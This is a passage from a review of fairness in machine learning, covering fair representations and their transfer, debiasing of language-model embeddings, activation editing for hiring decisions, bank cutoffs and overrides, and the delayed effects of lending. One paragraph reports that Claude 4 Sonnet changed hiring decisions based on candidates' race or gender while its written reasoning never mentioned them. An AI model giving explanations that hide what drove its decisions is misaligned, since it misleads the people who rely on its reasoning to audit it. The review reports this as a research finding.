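They built a benchmark called TransFair from 183,896 Californian census records, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and 218,415 health records, with age as the sensitive attribute. Each dataset has one training task and four new ones. To measure how closely two tasks are related, they counted how often people have the same answer to both, where 50% means the tasks are unrelated. Agreement ranged from 86.3% to 54.5% for the new census tasks and from 70.3% to 50% for the new health tasks.

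The researchers then tested five recent methods, including FARE, the decision-tree encoder with certified limits. All did reasonably well on tasks close to the training task and worse on the others. On weakly related health tasks, some of the representations led to larger gaps between groups than the raw data did. This may be because an encoder discards the medical details needed for a new task but leaves traces of age, so the new classifier relies on age instead.

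FARE achieved a reasonable balance of accuracy and fairness when the researchers fitted it directly to each new task, so the new tasks weren't simply harder. FARE seemed the best method on the training tasks, but another method did equally well or slightly better on some of the new ones. A test on one task can therefore lead a producer to choose the wrong method.

Training the encoder to reconstruct the inputs made FARE much better on weakly related tasks but worse on closely related ones, and it improved two other methods only slightly. This version of FARE could use up to 12,800 cells to describe people in more detail, but calculating a certificate was generally impossible above 200 cells.

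Madras and colleagues used ten health tasks, including the four in TransFair, and their adversarial encoder was fairer than the raw inputs on all four. The studies are hard to compare because Pouget and colleagues didn't test that encoder, divided patients at age 60 instead of 70, and measured demographic parity instead of equalized odds. Madras and colleagues also trained their encoder to reconstruct the inputs, and found that it worked better on new tasks when they didn't train it to predict the original outcome. Luo and colleagues, however, report that in their tests four earlier methods, including this one, became much less accurate without a training task.

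### Shared embeddings from foundation models

Reuse has become more important because many developers now start from the same large pretrained models (foundation models). Recent tests of these models' embeddings are encouraging but narrow.

*FairSplit* (2026) separates an embedding into a fair part for later users and a part that they should ignore. The researchers fitted it to photographs of celebrities, using gender as the sensitive attribute and high cheekbones as the trait to predict. They then trained a new linear classifier on the fair part to predict whether each person was young. Every measure of fairness improved for all three pretrained models tested, and the classifier kept at least 95% of the average precision of an uncorrected one. This is a good result for a task that was not used to fit the method, but both tasks used the same photographs.

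Other researchers have tested whether corrected embeddings remain useful. *IndicFairFace* (2026) reduced geographical bias in how image-text models represent Indian faces, then tested the models on 35 unrelated tasks, such as recognising cars and aircraft. Average accuracy fell by 0.13% for one model and by less than 1% for several others. The test didn't measure whether decisions on those tasks became fairer.

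In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) used LEACE to remove sex, race and age together from chest X-ray embeddings. This reduced the differences between age groups in how often a classifier wrongly labelled ill patients as healthy. But they fitted the edit to all the patients, including those in the test set, so the result doesn't show how well the edit would work on new patients. They also cite earlier evidence that a fairness gap measured at one hospital may differ at another.

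Sharing the encoder is more flexible than sharing a fixed representation. With the tabular model from Kenfack and colleagues, the representation changes with each user's data, so the impossibility results don't apply in the same way. However, each user must be willing to mark the right column as sensitive.

Users may also train a shared model further, which can change its biases. *From Global to Local* (2025) found that bias in different versions of CLIP didn't carry over consistently to the systems built on them. The researchers suggest that this happens because developers often connect CLIP to a frozen language model, so training pulls the image embeddings towards that model's representation, whichever version of CLIP they started with. In their tests, the embeddings from different versions became more alike after this training. A producer who corrects the original embeddings may therefore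 have little control over the bias of the finished system.

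## Unfairness that arises after the representation

Even after a producer delivers a perfectly corrected representation, each later step can make outcomes unequal again, and the producer doesn't control those steps. A bank that receives the representation may train the encoder further, add its own information, choose a cutoff and let staff overrule the result. The loans then change the finances of the people who get them.

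Fine-tuning, or further training, is hard to guard against because it can change the representation. Suppose a producer has set an encoder's weight on postcode to zero. The bank then fine-tunes the encoder on its own records, which include postcodes. Using postcode cuts the bank's mistakes from 500 to 440, so training raises the weight again. The producer's limit on the approval gap applied to the original representation, which the bank no longer uses.

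### Bias in embeddings and bias in applications

Most of the evidence on this step comes from language models. Researchers often judge a debiased model by its intrinsic bias, meaning the associations inside the model. Extrinsic bias is the difference in how a finished application treats groups. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether intrinsic bias predicts extrinsic bias.

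They measured intrinsic bias with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares the distances between sets of words. An embedding gets a high score if, for example, words for men are closer to words about careers and words for women are closer to words about family.

The researchers trained embeddings with two common methods, word2vec and fastText, and made them less or more biased. One technique removed up to 5% of the training text, either sentences that fitted a stereotype or sentences that contradicted it. The other moved the finished vectors, for example by pushing "she" and "housekeeper" apart. The researchers avoided deleting a single gender direction because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that this leaves words in much the same clusters.

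After each change to the embedding, the researchers froze it and trained an application on it. One application identified which person a pronoun refers to, and the others detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. The researchers then measured the gaps between groups in recall (the true positive rate) and precision (the share of positive answers that are correct).

| Application and type of bias | Did lower WEAT bias go with lower application bias? |
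|---|---|
| English pronouns, gender | Moderately with word2vec, but not with fastText |
| English hate speech, gender | Not overall. For recall, yes when they moved the vectors, but the reverse when they changed the text |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | No |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | Only for recall, with fastText, when they changed the text |

The choice of embedding method could reverse the bias. Before any changes, precision with fastText was 10 points higher for English hate speech aimed at men than for that aimed at women, but with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

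Part of the problem was how bias in the representation was measured. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists taken from the application tests, and found moderate to high correlations for pronouns but little or none for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) examined another intrinsic measure, which had correlated strongly with application bias, and found that it explained only 2.5% of the variation in that bias when the two came from different datasets.

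A better measure wouldn't fully justify debiasing embeddings. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues changed the embeddings but couldn't reliably move the application's bias in the intended direction.

### Bias before and after fine-tuning

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on RoBERTa, a larger language model that developers fine-tune as a whole. In one task, the model predicted people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. In the other, it classified almost 130,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages as toxic or not.

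The researchers changed the model before fine-tuning by debiasing its embeddings, adding random noise or replacing all its weights with random ones. Debiasing reduced the model's tendency to link occupations with particular pronouns, but the disparities in the occupation task barely changed. The fine-tuned model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a man's biography (one that originally used "he") as from a woman's.

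They also changed the fine-tuning data. The table shows the correlation between the pattern of bias after each change and the original pattern, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Task | Change | Correlation with the original bias |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | Debias the embeddings at 50 times the standard strength | 0.96 |
| Occupations | Start from random weights | 0.93 |
| Occupations | Balance men's and women's biographies in each occupation | 0.94 |
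| Toxic comments | Start from random weights | 0.64 |
| Toxic comments | Remove all comments that mention the identity groups from the fine-tuning data | 0.93 |
| Toxic comments | Start from random weights and remove those comments | 0.09 |

In the toxicity task, the model could learn prejudice from either pretraining or fine-tuning. RoBERTa classified the single word "gay" as toxic, probably because its pretraining data included people using the word as an insult. Removing the word from the fine-tuning data didn't remove that association. A model with random weights started without it, but even a few mentions in the fine-tuning data were enough to teach it the same bias. The bias went away only when the model started with random weights and the word was removed from the fine-tuning data.

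A statistical analysis suggested that the fine-tuning data mattered more than the original model. When women's share of an occupation's biographies was 10% higher, women's true positive rate relative to men's was 6.5% higher. A large reduction in the original model's bias was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that relative rate. But balancing the biographies had little effect, so women's share probably wasn't the direct cause. It may reflect subtler differences, such as the way people describe women in each job.

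Steed and colleagues tested only two English classification tasks, and other research is more favourable to early correction. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes training a model to be less biased on one task, then replacing its final layer and fine-tuning it on another task with no further correction. This reduced bias on the later task. The correction was made by fine-tuning on a task, which may explain why it lasted better than an edit to the embeddings.

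### Prompting and newer models

Many users now adapt a language model by writing prompts, which leave its weights unchanged. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested four models on 3,160 sentences about people in stereotypically male or female jobs. They first measured which occupation each model linked to a pronoun without a task prompt, then asked it whom the pronoun referred to. Across occupations, the biases measured in these two ways had a correlation of at least 0.94.

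Bias can shrink even when the correlation is high. If every bias halved, the correlation would be perfect. For Llama 3 70B, average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with a simple prompt. The researchers also used the same sentences for both measurements, which *Choose Your Lenses* suggests can inflate the correlation. They don't claim that the original bias caused the later one.

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, tested causation more directly by changing the model. They used questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. For each question, they measured

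gap = |P(stereotyped answer) − P(other answer)|

If the model gives "women" a probability of 70% and "men" 30%, the gap is 40 points. Training made the stereotyped answer less likely and the other answer more likely, and penalised any gap between their probabilities. It also penalised changes to the model's answers on neutral prompts, to preserve its general abilities.

The researchers then used three corrected models to make predictions from the German credit data, the Adult census data and newer employment records. Fairness improved in most settings without a significant loss of accuracy, whether they fine-tuned the models or only used their representations. Adding a correction for the specific task improved fairness further. This is better evidence that an early correction can make later decisions fairer, though only for gender. The training questions were also about social and economic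 circumstances, so the correction may not carry over as well to unrelated tasks.

Better association scores still aren't a safe substitute for testing decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title and describes a growing view that bias is a set of context-dependent measurements.

### Editing a model while it makes decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, corrected language models at the moment they made hiring decisions. They gave the models pairs of CVs that differed only in signs of race or gender, such as the name. With simple prompts that warned against discrimination, the models treated both CVs in a pair almost equally. Adding realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates,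 created gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates.

A recruiter would not have found the problem by reading the models' explanations. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the candidate's race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either.

The correction changes activations, the numbers that a model calculates at each layer as it reads. It has four steps:

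1. Run the model on artificial examples that differ by race or gender, and average the activations for each group.
2. Find the direction that separates the two averages, u, after adjusting for how much each number normally varies.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, b.
4. When the model reads a real CV, move every activation to that midpoint.

For a single direction, an activation v becomes

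v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose the average position along the direction is 3 for one group and −1 for the other. The midpoint is 1, so the edit sets every activation's position to 1 and leaves all other directions unchanged. Simply deleting the direction, which sets every position to zero, severely damaged some of the models.

Karvonen and Marks applied this edit to four open models at every layer and every word. The remaining gap was usually below one percentage point and always below 2.5. Scores on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The edit also worked when race appeared only indirectly, through membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college.

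Cleaning the training data changes the examples before a model learns from them, in the hope that it never learns the unfair association. Karvonen and Marks instead left the model's training and weights alone and edited its activations so that some of what it had learned couldn't influence a decision. The edit takes much less computation than retraining, but whoever runs the model must have access to its activations and apply the edit every time. It therefore doesn't protect applicants from an employer who chooses not to use it.

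Karvonen and Marks's result also differs from Achara and colleagues' finding that removing a direction for sex barely changed image models' predictions. Achara and colleagues removed the direction only from the layer before the final decision, while Karvonen and Marks edited every layer. The models and tasks differed too, so the choice of layers may not fully explain the difference. Nguyen and Tan's earlier attempt to remove race from smaller language models reduced bias by only about half and worked poorly with new prompts.

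The hiring test has a clear standard of fairness because the paired CVs are identical except for signals of race or gender. It doesn't address other differences between candidates' CVs, such as those caused by unequal access to education. The prompts lacked detailed job descriptions, and the test covered only two racial groups and two genders.

### From a score to a decision

Even if a representation and the score based on it reveal nothing about group membership, people can use the score unequally. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups, and in both the north and south of a city. If a bank's northern branch approves applicants who score above 40 and its southern branch approves those who score above 60, the northern branch will approve 60% of its applicants and the southern branch 40%.

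Since 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north, the bank approves

- 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% of group A
- 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 40% = 44% of group B

The 12-point gap comes entirely from the cutoffs. The branch acts as an extra input that the producer of the score never saw. One cutoff for the whole bank would remove the gap.

Staff can also change decisions one at a time. Suppose a model approves 250 of the 500 applicants in each group, and loan officers may overrule refusals. If the officers approve another 40 people in group A and 10 in group B, the approval rates become 58% and 52%. An audit of the model would find equal approval rates, so the bank would have to record and compare the final decisions to find the gap.

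Human review can correct a model's mistakes too, but the doctors in Obermeyer and colleagues' study of health care did little to correct the algorithm's bias.

Other software may also affect which candidates get a score, and a fair model can't help a candidate whom an earlier system left off the shortlist. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that summarise CVs and systems that rank them for a job. The summaries differed more often when the researchers changed a candidate's race than when they changed gender. The ranking systems sometimes reacted as strongly to changes unrelated to demographics as to demographic ones, so part of the unfairness may come from general unreliability.

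### How loans change the people who receive them

Fairness measures usually describe a decision at the moment somebody makes it. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what happens to borrowers' credit scores afterwards. In their simulation, a score rises by 75 points if the person repays and falls by 150 if they default. For a borrower whose chance of repaying is p, the expected change is

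Δ = 75p − 150(1 − p)

The expected change in a borrower's score is zero when p, the probability of repayment, is two thirds. Below that, a loan lowers the borrower's score on average, even if the person will probably repay. At 60%, for example, the expected change is −15 points. The average change for a group is the sum of its members' expected changes divided by the number of members, with a change of zero for anyone refused a loan.

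Suppose the bank now has 2,500 applicants in group A and 500 in group B, with the same base rates of 60% and 40%. It earns one unit of profit on each repaid loan and loses four on each default.

| Chance of repaying | People in A | People in B | Expected score change per loan | Expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,250 | 70 | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 70% | 150 | 50 | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| 40% | 250 | 130 | −60 | −2 |
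| 20% | 850 | 250 | −105 | −3 |

With no fairness rule, the bank lends only to people with a 90% chance of repaying. The table compares this policy with the most profitable policy under each of two fairness rules, and with a policy chosen to raise group B's scores as much as possible.

| Policy | Approved in A | Approved in B | Bank's profit | Average score change in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 50% | 14% | 660 | +7.4 |
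| Demographic parity | 50% | 50% | 375 | −7.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 33% | 24% | 418 | +8.1 |
| Raise B's scores | 50% | 24% | 635 | +8.1 |

Under demographic parity, the bank makes 250 loans to group B, and 100 of those borrowers default. It accepts these losses because group A is five times as large, and approving fewer people in both groups would mean refusing too many of A's reliable borrowers. Group B gets many more loans, but its average credit score falls.

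Equal opportunity avoids this harm to B, but partly by levelling down. The bank approves 49% of the people who will repay in each group, so it makes over 400 fewer loans in A. The last policy helps B as much without reducing loans to A, and costs the bank less than 4% of its profit. Liu and colleagues propose this kind of policy, which limits lost profit and then improves the disadvantaged group's outcomes as much as possible within that limit.

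A representation that perfectly hides group membership would rule out that policy, because every decision based on the representation approves both groups at the same rate. This protection against unequal treatment can therefore prevent a lender from choosing a different rate that would help the disadvantaged group more.

Liu and colleagues applied their model to the American credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, comparing Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times what it earned from a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, but equal opportunity and ordinary profit-seeking did not. When a default cost ten times as much, the bank lent more cautiously and no policy lowered the average. Liu and colleagues also prove that neither fairness rule is always better for the disadvantaged group.

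These results depend on assumed score changes, not changes observed in borrowers after they received loans. The model also covers only one round of lending and treats a refusal as having no effect, although someone refused a loan might lose a chance to buy a home or start a business.

False records can change the conclusion. Liu and colleagues show that a fairness rule is more likely to help when a bank underestimates a group's scores and so lends that group too little. The second bank recorded some of group B's repayments as defaults, so it might have good reason to lend the group more. But if its staff kept making false entries and reported them to credit agencies, some borrowers would repay their loans and still lose points. The bank would need to correct its recording process as well as its lending.

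Later work tries to account for these effects during training. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that keeps the chance of returning a model with unfair long-term effects below a limit the user sets. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) adds that economic changes and people's choices about whether to apply can alter the pool of applicants, so developers must keep checking fairness after deployment.

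### The structural objection

All these remedies leave the system's purpose largely unquestioned. Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, argue that describing the problem as biased data hides the people and organisations with the power to decide what to collect, how to label it and whether to build the system at all.

One example is Facebook's "real name" policy. In 2015, Facebook's software rejected the names of hundreds of Indigenous North American users, and the company cancelled their accounts. Engineers could add more Indigenous names to the training data, but that wouldn't settle who should decide what counts as a real name, or whether Facebook needs the policy.

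The same objection applies to the people who label data. Miceli and colleagues interviewed workers in Argentina who earned about $1.80 an hour, and others in Venezuela who depended on online labelling platforms for income. Clients and managers tell such workers which labels to use, and platforms can ban those who don't follow instructions. Yet researchers often treat labellers' personal opinions as a source of bias.

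How to correct the labels depends on what caused the errors. Taking the majority answer from five workers will remove many of their independent mistakes, but it won't remove a mistake that all five make because they follow the same faulty instruction. Someone would have to change the instruction, and a worker who fears losing access to the platform may not point out the fault. The paper is a commentary and doesn't measure how many labelling errors have each cause.

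Miceli and colleagues also reject the idea that a dataset has one true, unbiased version. This claim is more convincing for categories such as race or a "real" name than for whether a borrower made a payment. A payment record also depends on someone's rule about when a late payment becomes a default, but an auditor can still check whether staff applied that rule consistently.

### Whether a partial remedy still helps

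One reply is that people harmed by a system now shouldn't have to wait for a change in who controls it. Miceli and colleagues partly agree, writing that debiasing "sometimes" reduces harm. But they worry that technical corrections distract from larger questions and leave powerful organisations free to use the systems as they wish.

The health care study supports the reply. Changing the outcome the algorithm predicted removed most of the measured bias without first redesigning the health system. But the study also supports the structural objection, because the manufacturer had chosen cost as the outcome and had to cooperate in testing a replacement. The algorithm's scores improved, but that doesn't establish that patients' health did.

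Facial recognition is a harder case, because a more accurate system can lead to wider use. Suppose police scan 1,000 people from a minority group and the system wrongly identifies 2% of them, or 20 people, as suspects. Engineers then improve the training data and reduce the error rate to 0.5%. If the police still scan 1,000 people, the system misidentifies only five. If they scan 5,000 because the system has improved, it misidentifies 25, even though the error rate is a quarter of what it was. Miceli and colleagues add that correct identifications can also cause harm when an oppressive government uses them for surveillance.

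A lower error rate by itself shows a benefit only if the system's use stays the same. To tell whether a correction helped, an auditor would also have to count the people the system affects, record what happens to them, and compare those outcomes with what would happen without the system.
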